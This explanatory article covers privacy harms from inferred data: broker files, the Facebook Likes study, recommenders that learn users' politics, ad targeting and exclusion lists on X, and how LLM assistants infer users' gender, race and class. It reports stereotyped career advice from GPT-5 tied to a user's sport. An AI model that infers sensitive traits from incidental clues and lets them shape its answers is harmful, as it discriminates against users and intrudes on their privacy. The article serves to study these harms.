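# Privacy harms when AI systems infer people's hidden preferences and intentions from behaviour

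## What does it mean for a system to infer what you never told it?

Inferred data are statements or scores about a person that the person did not supply and that a computer system derived from other data. A shop can estimate from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, and a video service can estimate from viewing habits which party a viewer votes for. Recommender systems (the software that picks the next video, post or product), advertising platforms, data brokers (companies that compile and sell files on people) and AI assistants all make such estimates. They use behavioural traces, which are records of what a person did, such as clicks, pauses, purchases, searches and messages. A person's profile is the set of traces and estimates that one system holds about them.

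Such profiles can be very detailed. Colin Lecher's *Who’s buying your personal data* (2026), published by The Markup, a US news site that investigates technology, examines files that consumers requested from the broker Acxiom under new state privacy laws. The files held predictions in more than 3,000 categories, including alcohol use, body mass index, food insecurity and the likelihood of responding to an offer to consolidate a student loan. One Oregon woman's file ran to 58 pages, and she said much of it was incorrect. Brokers typically don't see medical records or bank accounts. They estimate wealth from where people live, what they have bought and what similar consumers are worth, according to a companion piece, *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026).

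### Declared, observed and inferred data

Suppose a woman applies for a store card on a shopping site and states on the form that she owes £9,000 elsewhere. That figure is declared data. A week later, she spends six minutes on the site's debt-advice page late in the evening. The server records the page, the hour and the duration, which are observed data. Software then compares her record with those of other customers and adds "serious debt: 34%" to her profile. The 34% is inferred data, which she never stated, either on a form or through her actions.

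The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* makes nearly the same distinctions, between volunteered, observed and derived data. It also reproduces a ranking of how aware people tend to be of each kind. Awareness is high for a form or a social media post, medium for a loyalty card, and low for both statistical scores and the time someone pauses over one part of a screen. A person can therefore be careful about everything she knowingly hands over and still have little idea what her profile contains.

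The kinds of data differ in how they came about, whatever their content. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) give a simple example. A customer who states her age has provided it, while a company that calculates her age from her date of birth has inferred it. They also distinguish inference from transfer. If the shopping site sells the £9,000 figure to a lender, the lender has obtained existing data indirectly rather than inferring it. People could hardly declare some facts about themselves. Few know their own life expectancy or their chance of developing a particular disease, so a system that estimates these may hold information about them that they have never known.

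In practice, facts and estimates become harder to tell apart once companies trade estimates, because a buyer can treat the seller's probabilities as facts. Custers (2018), in *Profiling as inferred data*, describes an insurer that buys a file containing both incomes and credit scores. If the scores already depend on income, income counts twice in the premium, once directly and once through the score.

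### Traits, states, preferences, beliefs and intentions

The things a system might infer differ in how long they last and in what makes an inference about them correct. A trait, such as a tendency to worry, is stable over years. A state, such as panic on the night a bill arrives or the urgency of needing cash by Friday, passes in hours or days. A preference is a ranking of options, such as one fixed monthly payment over several small ones. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a consolidation loan would make the interest disappear. An intention is a plan to act, such as applying for that loan this week. A circumstance, such as being in debt, may last for months and then end.

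The visit to the debt-advice page is some evidence for every item in that paragraph, but a student writing an essay or a man whose brother is in trouble would also visit it.

Advertisers sort people along similar lines. Google's *About audience segments* distinguishes between "affinity" groups, which reflect lifestyles and habits, "in-market" groups, and life events. A working group of the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry body, divides inferred data into interest, intent and personality, and lists the traces used to infer each: links clicked and time on a page for interest, site searches and downloads for intent, and word usage and choice of avatar for personality. These lists describe what companies look for, but they aren't evidence that the traces measure interest, intent or personality. A search is a much more direct sign that someone plans to buy something than an avatar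 is of their personality.

### Inference as a change in probability

Profiling usually has three stages: collecting data, finding correlations in them, and applying a correlation to an individual. This description comes from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) of the Article 29 Working Party, then the European Union's advisory body on data protection. The third stage updates the probability that something is true of the individual.

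Suppose a site has 10,000 users and 5% of them, 500 people, are in serious debt. That 5% is the base rate, the share of a population with a trait before anyone looks at evidence about an individual. In a given week 40% of the people in debt visit the debt-advice page, which makes 200 visitors. Of the other 9,500 users only 4% visit, but 4% of a large group is still 380 people. The page has therefore had 580 visitors, and 200 of them are in debt:

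200 / (200 + 380) ≈ 34%

One visit has raised the estimate from 5% to about 34%. The visit is ten times as common among people in debt as among the rest (40% against 4%). Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and it alone determines how far the visit shifts the odds. The odds of debt start at 1 to 19, and multiplying by ten makes them 10 to 19, or about 34%.

A second clue, perhaps a switch to cheaper brands, might be three times as common among people in debt. That would raise the odds to 30 to 19, a probability of about 61%. Neither clue is close to proof, and even with both, roughly four in ten people with this record are not in serious debt.

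The multiplication is valid only if the second clue is independent of the first, meaning that among people in debt, those who visited the page are just as likely to switch brands as those who did not, and the same is true among people not in debt. A second visit to the same page ten minutes later is far from independent of the first, so a system that multiplies it in as new evidence will greatly overstate how certain its inference is.

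Not visiting also carries information, so even a user who leaves no trace gets a score. Of the 9,420 people who stayed away, 300 are in debt, so the estimated chance that any one of them is in debt falls from 5% to a little over 3%.

### The Facebook Likes study

Researchers had predicted age, gender and occupation from web browsing logs before a 2013 study of Facebook made the issue widely known. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 US volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and their Likes, which users give to a page, a band or a joke to show approval. Volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each. Kosinski and his colleagues built a grid with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, put a 1 wherever a person had liked something, and compressed each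 row to 100 numbers or fewer. They then predicted each attribute from those numbers with a standard statistical model (logistic regression for yes-or-no attributes), and tested the models on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.95 for telling African American from white users, 0.88 for telling gay from heterosexual men and 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans. An AUC of 0.85 means that the model correctly ranks 85% of randomly chosen pairs of one Democrat and one Republican, compared with 50% for guessing. It does not mean that the model puts 85% of all users in the right party, and the two percentages differ widely when a trait is rare. The abstract does little to prevent this confusion, because it describes the model as discriminating correctly between gay and heterosexual men in 88% "of cases".

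Predictions were less accurate for passing or changeable things. Relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes scored between 0.65 and 0.73. For satisfaction with life, the correlation between prediction and questionnaire score was 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Kosinski and colleagues suspected that mood swings made the measure less accurate. Each additional Like improved accuracy by less than the one before, and even a single random Like gave better predictions than guessing.

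The sample calls for some caution. The volunteers were about 25 years old on average, and the researchers assigned ethnicity by looking at profile pictures. They counted a man as gay if his profile stated an interest only in men, so the gay men used to train and test the model had all disclosed it. The study could not test how well the model would do on men who were hiding that they were gay, and who may also be careful about what they like, though this case matters most for privacy.

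Later work inferred more attributes from more kinds of data. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. That is accurate enough to be useful to a marketer, but not to estimate one person's salary reliably. Large language models have since removed the need to fit a separate model for each attribute. Security researchers have shown that these models can infer sensitive attributes from the text and images users supply. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) builds on this finding and studies how people judge inferences drawn from their own conversation histories.

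### Proxies, and why discretion fails

In the Likes study, fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The predictions relied on popular, innocuous Likes, such as Britney Spears or "Desperate Housewives", each only moderately informative. Such Likes are proxies, meaning that they seem harmless but correlate with something the person may wish to keep private. The correlation need not make sense to anyone; for example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

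A system can use proxies to infer sensitive facts about people even if they follow the common advice to share nothing sensitive. In the debt example, the two rates, 40% and 4%, came from other users, some of whom had revealed their debts on a form or by missing a payment. Once a company has learned these rates, it can apply the ratio to someone who has said nothing. To prevent this, she would have to avoid every act that people in debt do more often than others, and she has no way of knowing which acts those are.

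Banning a sensitive advertising category does not remove its proxies. In January 2022 Facebook withdrew advertising options that referred to politics, race, religion, health or sexual orientation. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) examines what political advertisers did in the five weeks before that year's US midterm elections. More than 22,000 accounts had active political ads, and they used over 19,000 interests, demographics and behaviours to choose audiences. The researchers measured how far each option's audience skewed by party or race, whatever the option was called, and found that advertisers had spent millions of dollars targeting or excluding people by strongly skewed options. For example, an interest in country music selects mostly white users, and an interest in R'n'B selects mostly Black users. The data cannot show that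 the advertiser had race in mind in each case, but people left out of the audience miss the ad whatever the intent.

AI agents carry out tasks by sending requests to outside services, and the log of those requests and their results is a newer source of information about users. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) tested whether an observer could reconstruct a user's profile from that log. Ordinary, legitimate requests revealed a variety of attributes that the user had not disclosed, but the observer got only 35 of 16,000 specific identifiers right. The users were synthetic, with 17 attributes each, so the experiment shows that this kind of inference is possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed with real people.

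### Labels, and patterns that nobody has named

Some inferences are stored as written labels. *From “heavy purchasers” of pregnancy tests to the depression-prone* (The Markup, 2023) analyses a file of 650,000 named audience segments from Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft. The segments include "Credit Crunched - City Families", "Neuroticism - Easily Deflated" and "Tough Times". The credit bureau Experian offers marketers audiences by "debt profile, including type and overall burden". Such labels can be crude or false, but people can at least read them. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked a supermarket chain for his data, found himself under "Tough Times", and could say that the income figures were far off.

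A label can also be wrong and still be useful to advertisers. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Facebook associated an interest in "The Breakfast Club (movie)" mainly with Black users. They suspect that Facebook had confused the 1985 film with a radio show of the same name. An advertiser could still use the label to reach or avoid Black users, because Facebook had assigned it mainly to them.

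A system may also infer something about a person without having a label for it. Until recently, engineers chose which signals an advertising model received, and Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) reports thousands of these hand-built signals in its system. The company has since moved to models that learn directly from the sequence of a person's actions, and its *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026) lists continued reliance on manual feature engineering among the drawbacks of some designs. A model that learns this way represents a person as a long list of numbers. Those numbers may contain a pattern that people in debt share and others mostly lack, and the model may use it to decide who sees loan advertisements, even though the word "debt" appears nowhere in the system.

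Such a model seems to have inferred something about people's debts, even though it holds no statement about them, if it sends loan offers to people in debt at many times the usual rate. It then treats those people as it would if it held the label. An experiment with Facebook's "lookalike" tool, which takes an advertiser's list of people and finds others who resemble them, supports this. After Facebook agreed in 2019 to remove certain demographic features from the inputs of a modified version, *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) tested both versions with source lists deliberately skewed by gender, age, race or politics. Both returned skewed audiences, and removing the features made little difference.

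It is harder to measure how much advertising works without any named interest. In the sample used for *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), 76.4% of sensitive financial ads had no targeted interest. Some of those advertisers will have selected people by age or location, or uploaded a customer list, so the figure doesn't show how many ads relied on unnamed patterns. Still, a user who deleted every interest listed in her settings would not have changed how most of the sensitive financial ads were targeted.

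## How do recommenders and advertising systems learn your interests and beliefs?

Recommenders and advertising systems learn about users mainly by predicting what those users will do next. A platform logs what each user clicks, shares and follows, fits a model to those records, and shows users whatever the model scores highest for them. The model encodes users' beliefs because those beliefs help to predict behaviour, whether or not anyone at the company wanted to know them.

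### From a log of clicks to a ranked feed

Many recommenders use matrix factorisation, which starts from a grid of users and items (posts, videos or accounts) like the one in the Facebook Likes study. Most of the cells are empty because each user sees only a tiny fraction of the items. The model gives every user and every item a short list of numbers called an embedding. To predict how well a user and an item match, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

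Take a user whose embedding is (0.9, −0.2), post A at (0.8, 0.1) and post B at (−0.5, 0.6):

A: 0.9 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.1 = 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70

B: 0.9 × (−0.5) + (−0.2) × 0.6 = −0.45 − 0.12 = −0.57

The recommender would therefore show her A above B. The numbers in the embeddings start out random, and training corrects them a little at a time. If she shares post A, the log records a 1, so the score of 0.70 was 0.30 too low. A small correction moves her embedding to about (0.92, −0.20) and the post's to (0.83, 0.09), which raises the score to 0.75. If she ignores a post, training moves her embedding and the post's apart. After millions of corrections, users who behave alike have similar embeddings.

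A real feed has more stages. X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its recommender code, but not the trained models or the settings it runs with. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how that code builds the "For You" feed. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others found through models of the user's interests. One of these models sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. The system drops posts more than 48 hours old, and a ranking model then predicts 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the chance that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it.

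A post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Multipliers then adjust the score; with the default settings, a reply from an account the user doesn't follow keeps only 56% of it. The system also removes posts it has flagged as unsafe and mixes in advertisements. All 30 weights are zero in the released code because X sets the real values elsewhere, so outsiders can see which actions X predicts but not how much each one affects the score. A high score means the user will probably react to a post, not necessarily that they want to see it.

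### How politics becomes a direction

People who share one left-wing politician's posts might also tend to share union news and climate campaigns, and rarely share anything from nationalist parties. A model represents each user with a limited list of numbers, which it uses to predict their reactions to millions of items. A number that is high for these users and the posts they share, and low for opposing users and posts, improves thousands of predictions at once. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce prediction error, so it tends to produce one like this even if the log contains only shares.

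The pattern may be spread over many of the numbers in the list, so researchers look for a direction in the embedding, which is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers that gives each user one position on a line.

Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) tested this explanation in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* by training a simple recommender on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared. A left-right direction that was independent of age and gender formed in the embedding. The experiment shows that data on what users share are enough to produce a political direction, but it doesn't show that X's system contains one, because the researchers used their own recommender.

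### Reconstructing X's contact recommender

For *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) recruited 682 volunteers in France, who installed a browser extension that recorded the accounts X suggested to them under "Who to follow". The extension collected about 2.5 million suggestions between January 2023 and May 2024.

X does not disclose its embeddings, but its engineers have described the design in scientific papers. Each account is represented by 256 numbers, and a score comes from multiplying and adding as in the example above. Working backwards from this design, the researchers searched for the positions of 26,509 accounts that best reproduced X's suggestions, together with 4.4 million records of who followed whom. They held back a tenth of the data for testing. Given one account that X had suggested and a friend of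 a friend that it had not, the reconstruction scored the suggested account higher about 70% of the time. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the reconstruction is far from an exact copy of X's system.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then tested whether the reconstruction captured users' politics. For 8,249 of the accounts, they had estimated left-right positions from an existing dataset, based on which members of parliament each user followed. The dataset's compilers had set the scale using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties between 0 (left) and 10 (right). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched the 256 dimensions for the direction that best matched these estimates, and found one with a correlation of 0.887. With 256 numbers to combine, some direction will always fit a little by chance, so they shuffled the estimates thousands of times and repeated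 the search. They found that a correlation of only about 0.19 would have been statistically significant.

The direction also put people in the expected order by party. Followers of MPs from the left-wing La France Insoumise were to the left of those who followed President Macron's Renaissance, who were to the left of those who followed the Rassemblement National. Other directions matched hostility to elites (0.863), interest in news (0.848), age (0.562) and gender (0.384). Users' left-right positions correlated only weakly with their positions on the age and gender directions, so the political pattern did not simply reflect age or gender.

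The correlation of 0.887 needs some caution. The reconstruction and the political estimates both draw on who follows whom, which may account for some of the agreement. The dataset covers only people who follow at least three members of parliament, and they are probably easier to place than people who never engage with politics online. Those 8,249 people were also not surveyed about their views. The volunteers did state their own political positions, but the researchers used the answers only to check the estimates. Even if the correlation is accurate, it leaves about a fifth of the variation in political position unexplained, so the system could still misplace many individuals.

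### What happened when they removed it

In the two-number example, suppose the first number is the political direction and the second reflects subject matter, with negative values for economics and positive ones for sport. A new post, C, at (−0.7, −0.5), is about economics and comes from the other political side. Removing the political direction means deleting the first number from every embedding, which leaves only the second to multiply.

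| Post | Embedding | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.6) | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| C | (−0.7, −0.5) | −0.53 | 0.10 |

Post C now ranks first, so the user, whose second number indicates a slight preference for economics, sees a post on that subject by someone she disagrees with.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did the same in 256 dimensions. Removing one direction may leave weaker traces of politics in others, so they repeated the procedure until no remaining direction correlated significantly with left-right position. They then computed 50 suggestions for each user from the original embeddings and 50 from the altered ones. The political spread of the suggested accounts widened by about half a standard deviation. The accounts' interest in news and the topics they posted about hardly changed. The topic similarity was 0.948, where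 1 means identical.

This is encouraging, but similarity of topic is a narrow measure of relevance. Nobody received the altered suggestions, so we don't know from this experiment whether people would have followed the suggested accounts. The altered embeddings also held 20.6% less information about which accounts X had actually suggested. So in the reconstruction, the political direction helped determine whom X recommended, and removing it led to suggestions of different people who talked about much the same things.

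The gain in diversity may not carry over to other systems. Slides on a related French experiment, *Identification and reduction of political information in algorithmic representation on recommender systems*, report that reducing political information lowered both bias and diversity, and attribute this to recommendations of mainstream media. A political direction also does not always lead a recommender to suggest like-minded people. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found that X showed left- and right-leaning test accounts mostly users from their own side. But in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), test accounts started from a Republican candidate and then followed Twitter's suggestions, and on average fewer than 20% of their friends ended up being right-leaning.

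### Why Community Notes has to place its raters

The contact recommender seems to learn users' politics as a by-product, but another part of X, Community Notes, cannot work without inferring them. Volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so that the larger camp can't outvote the smaller one. X therefore has to estimate who usually disagrees with whom, and it does so from the ratings alone.

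The model counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating by a version of matrix factorisation:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale, and their product is positive when both lie on the same side of zero. The base model shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and rejects it if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or below, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

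Suppose two raters of average generosity are at +1 and −1 on the scale, and *μ* is 0.5. If both call a note helpful, the model must satisfy 1 = 0.5 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ and 1 = 0.5 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ. This gives *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.5, and X shows the note. If only the rater at +1 finds it helpful, the second equation becomes 0 = 0.5 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ. Then *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0, so the model attributes the helpful rating to shared politics and X keeps the note hidden. The real model also penalises large values, which this example ignores. X needs the raters' positions to distinguish a note that both sides like from one that only one side likes.

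The formula has no term for left or right, so the scale could in principle reflect some other disagreement. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, checked this with 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. In 13 countries, they estimated the politics of people whose posts had attracted notes, again from the members of parliament those people followed, and tested whether this predicted which side of zero a note fell on. The AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, averaged 0.808 and ranged from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats fell on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the scale also reflected attitudes to elites.

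This is strong evidence that the scale is political, though it is less direct for the raters. X publishes their ratings but nothing about their politics or demographics, so the researchers measured the politics of the people who wrote the posts. For American raters, they also found that a rater's position on the scale correlated at 0.744 with the political lean of the news outlets the rater cited.

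The design also weakens moderation, because people on opposing sides rarely approve of the same note on a divisive subject. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election notes became public, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks.

One proposed improvement would require X to infer more about each rater. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings and found a second scale, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. They argue for a model that allows more than one kind of disagreement. Such a model could recognise more kinds of agreement between opponents, but it would also estimate a second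 belief for each of about a million people.

### Segments, lookalikes and the auction

Advertisers usually choose an audience, and the platform then uses its predictions to decide who within it sees the ad. The simplest choice is a ready-made segment. X offers advertisers more than 10,000 "conversation topics", which in June 2025 included "Politician: Marine Le Pen" and "Political affiliation - Rassemblement National". Advertisers on X can also enter keywords to reach or exclude people who have recently used those words or engaged with posts that contain them.

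An advertiser can build a lookalike audience without choosing a topic, by supplying a list of customers or, on X, naming an account whose followers it wants to match. One simple way to find similar people is to average the customers' embeddings and pick the users closest to that average. Two customers at (0.8, −0.3) and (1.0, −0.1) have an average of (0.9, −0.2), which is the same position as the user in the earlier example. If those customers are donors to a party, she will get the party's ad although she has never expressed a political view. This helps explain why Facebook's lookalike tool kept returning skewed audiences after the company removed demographic features from the tool's inputs.

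Each time someone opens an app, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose audiences include that person. Advertisers often bid for a result, such as a sale, rather than for a view. The platform multiplies each bid by the predicted probability that this person will produce the result, usually adjusts for the ad's quality, and shows the ad with the highest score.

Suppose a shoe shop will pay £10 for a sale and a lender will pay £40 for a loan application. For a typical user, the model predicts a 1% chance of buying the shoes and a 0.1% chance of applying for the loan. Showing the shoe ad is worth 10p to the platform and showing the loan ad is worth 4p, so the platform shows the shoe ad. The woman who read the debt-advice page late at night behaves like past applicants, so the model predicts a 0.5% chance that she will apply. Showing her the loan ad is worth 20p, so the platform shows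 her that one instead. The ad therefore reaches a person in debt, even though the lender asked for applications from anyone in the country.

### Exclusion lists on X

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish a repository of the ads they show, with the main targeting criteria. Facebook and Instagram disclose only age, gender and location, but X also discloses keywords. In *When Personal Becomes Profitable*, written for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2025) examined ads that selected advertisers ran between September 2023 and May 2025. Many of the ads were set to exclude people who used any of a long list of words.

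| Advertiser and country | Ads with the list | Times shown | Excluded terms included |
|---|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies, France | 86 | 86.3 million | Green politicians, Greta Thunberg, "Kosher", "Mahomet" |
| Dell, Germany | 10 | 98.3 million | "#AfD", "#lesbisch" |
| Saudi Public Investment Fund, France | 63 | 62.7 million | "#Jews", "#gay", "#Sertraline" |
| BP, Germany | 9 | 31.9 million | "transgender", "grindr", "sunni" |
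| McDonald's, France | 10 | 59.3 million | a trade union branch, the French for "suicidal" |

Dell's French ads also excluded "#Juifs" (Jews), "#gay" and the names of some 20 medicines. AI Forensics' summary page, *When Personal Becomes Profitable*, describes Dell as targeting people with such interests, but the full report lists the terms as exclusions. Other advertisers did target people this way. The fashion retailer Shein, for example, aimed ads in France at users of "melenchon", "lfi" (Mélenchon's left-wing party) and "allah".

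Some of these advertisers may have wanted to keep their brands away from upsetting subjects. Many lists mix party names with words such as "war" and "hostage", and six companies used nearly the same list, which Bouchaud suggests may have come from shared advertising agencies. But X's tool excludes people as well as pages. If a list includes "kosher", anyone who has posted the word or liked a post containing it won't be shown the ad anywhere on the site. This will exclude many observant Jews, along with some people who only mentioned a kosher restaurant. Bouchaud could not tell from the data how many people each list excluded. X also refused automated access to the repository, so Bouchaud could examine only hand-picked advertisers and could not estimate how common the practice is.

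Ad targeting systems can mistake a person's research for their beliefs. Civitates' *Profiting from the personal* reports that Bouchaud discovered the problem after receiving an ad whose targeting implied that they were far right. Bouchaud had been researching political extremism, and researchers leave much the same traces as supporters when they read about it.

X's advertising policy stated that "Using keywords to target customers based on sensitive categories is not permitted" and listed political affiliation as one of those categories, but the company was selling advertisers a topic with "Political affiliation" in its name. In July 2025 nine civil society groups complained to regulators, and CDT's *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) argues that the ads relied on data that European law bars platforms from using for ad targeting. The European Commission fined X €120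 million that December for failings in its ad repository, its paid checkmarks and researchers' access to data, not for its ad targeting. A year earlier, the EU's data protection supervisor had ruled that the Commission itself acted illegally by running ads on X that excluded users of terms such as "Marine Le Pen" and "Christian".

Even X's repository leaves out some targeting criteria. For example, it does not disclose that the French utility EDF aimed an ad at users who resembled followers of Greta Thunberg and the French Green party, which volunteers discovered by downloading their own data from X. Keywords may also matter less in future. According to Social Media Today, X has told advertisers that the largest update in its ad platform's history makes its targeting better at interpreting user behaviour. If ads depend more on learned predictions, a published list of keywords will reveal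 less about who saw an ad and why.

### Is an unnamed pattern a profile?

An exclusion list shows what the advertiser asked for, but as far as is known, nobody at X asked its contact recommender to learn users' politics, and it has no field labelled "conservative". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, call this passive profiling and argue that the law should cover it. The political pattern it learned affects what people see, and researchers can now locate it, so a platform can no longer claim not to know what its system computes. If the law ignored such patterns, a company could find the political direction in its own embedding and use it to sell targeted ads while maintaining that it had never classified anyone.

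One argument against a broad definition is that a direction has no meaning until someone compares it with known political positions. The researchers needed estimates for 8,249 people before they could interpret it. Without those estimates, a platform has 256 unlabelled numbers per user. A broad definition would also put music and film services in the same class as a party's list of likely voters, because politics shapes so much online behaviour that almost any accurate recommender will contain a similar pattern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge this problem and describe a "double bind", in which a narrow rule invites abuse and a broad one makes a vast family of AI systems unlawful.

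Bekavac and Mayer found that when X switches on the relevant part of its system, its language model Grok labels each post as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as "used only for metrics tracking", and nothing in the released code uses it to rank posts. An optional log can record how many posts of each kind a user has seen. So X has a political label that seems to have no effect on the feed, but it probably also has an unlabelled direction that does affect whom it recommends. A rule that covered only named categories would miss that direction.

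It makes more sense to ask whether a pattern changes how the system treats people, and whether the company can read it or let advertisers use it. A platform could answer the first question by repeating the removal experiment, which takes the direction out and checks whether the recommendations change. But it would first have to estimate the politics of thousands of ordinary users, which the law restricts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest instead using politicians and parties, whose positions are public, and training the model so that it cannot predict which side they are on. This would avoid classifying ordinary users, though it might miss political patterns that appear in voters' behaviour but not in politicians' accounts.

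## How does an AI assistant build a picture of its user?

An AI assistant builds its picture of a user mainly from what the user tells it. A recommender has to work from clicks and shares, but people describe their problems to an assistant in full sentences, often with the reasons. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have also learned from huge amounts of text which names, jobs and hobbies tend to go together, so a detail that a user mentions in passing can affect an answer about something else.

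### Where the picture is kept

Suppose the woman who read the debt-advice page asks an assistant to help her write to her landlord, because her rent will be a week late. Information about her may now exist in three places.

An AI assistant builds its picture of a user partly from the conversation itself. The app gives the model the earlier messages along with each new one, so anything the user has typed can influence every later answer in that conversation.

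An assistant can also build a picture of its user through memory, a set of notes that the assistant stores and the app adds to later conversations. A note might read "User is behind on her rent". If that user asks for holiday ideas six months later, the model may process the note along with her question.

The picture also exists in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, then revises the list in a series of layers. As in an advertising model, these numbers may contain an unlabelled pattern, such as one that also appears when users say they are poor. The model computes the numbers afresh from the text, so she has no record of them to inspect. Even if she deletes a note, the pattern will return whenever the remaining text contains the same clues.

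### What a model infers from a name or a sport

Researchers can examine activations only in models whose internals are public. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, studied four of these. They wrote 2,500 messages in which a user stated their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). The messages also mentioned other people with different traits, so that a poor user with a rich neighbour would not count as rich. For each trait, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two groups, much as they had looked for a political direction in X's recommender. In the three larger models, the directions separated the groups with an AUC above 0.98.

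The researchers then applied the same directions to messages that stated none of these traits. In Magistral, a French model, the gender direction matched the usual gender of first names with an AUC of 0.989, and the race direction matched the most common race for surnames with an AUC of 0.984. When a user mentioned a job, the message's position on the gender direction correlated with the real share of women in that job, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the larger models. Class was harder to infer, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between the class direction and hourly wages. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS also placed sports along the gender direction, with basketball and soccer at the male end and volleyball and softball at the female end.

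A model might contain such a pattern without using it. To check, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti altered the activations while the models were writing. When they pushed the activations along the race direction, the models' guesses about a user's parents' country of origin changed from Nigeria to France. The pattern can therefore affect answers, though the researchers had to strengthen it artificially.

OpenAI keeps the internals of GPT-5 private, so the researchers could test only its answers. They added a memory note about the user's sport and asked which of two jobs would suit the user, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. According to the paper's text, GPT-5 recommended the male-associated job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was male-associated and 62.5% when it was female-associated. A caption in the paper instead describes these figures as the share of stereotypical recommendations,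 which would mean that users with female-associated sports got the male-associated job only 37.5% of the time. The sport changed the career advice under either reading, by about 20 percentage points according to the text and about 45 according to the caption.

When users asked for the same advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. A test that only stated the user's gender would therefore have missed the effect of the sport.

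GPT-5 may have produced this result without inferring gender. Boxing may appear near some jobs more often than others in its training text, and that association could influence the answer directly. The user would get the same stereotyped advice, but in that case removing a gender pattern from the model might not fix it.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), found weaker and less consistent effects. The researchers put 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They chose questions whose answers should not depend on the user's race or gender, and signalled race through a first name, earlier conversations, African American dialect or an outright statement. Names and earlier conversations produced little or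 no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and outright statements often produced a difference, but its direction varied. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, some clues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

Tonneau and colleagues also measured how far each clue to a user's race shifted the answer to each question. The shifts correlated at about 0.98 when the same type of clue signalled a Black user and a White user, but at only about 0.66 when different types of clue signalled the same race. The models responded more to how a user revealed their race than to which race it was.

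The difference between the studies may come partly from their questions. The salary prompts gave the job, location, education and experience, while the GPT-5 career test gave the model only a sport and two job titles. A weak clue is likely to matter more when the model has little other information. Even adding one emoji to a message changed the predicted gender in 15% of cases in an experiment described in *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

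### What ChatGPT writes down

Assistant memory is easier to study because the notes are in plain language. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of their data under European law and donated them. ChatGPT saves notes with an internal tool called "bio", and each use leaves an entry in the user's data. The researchers found 2,050 notes this way, from 65 of the 80 users. In the conversations that produced notes, ChatGPT saved one for about every 11 user messages.

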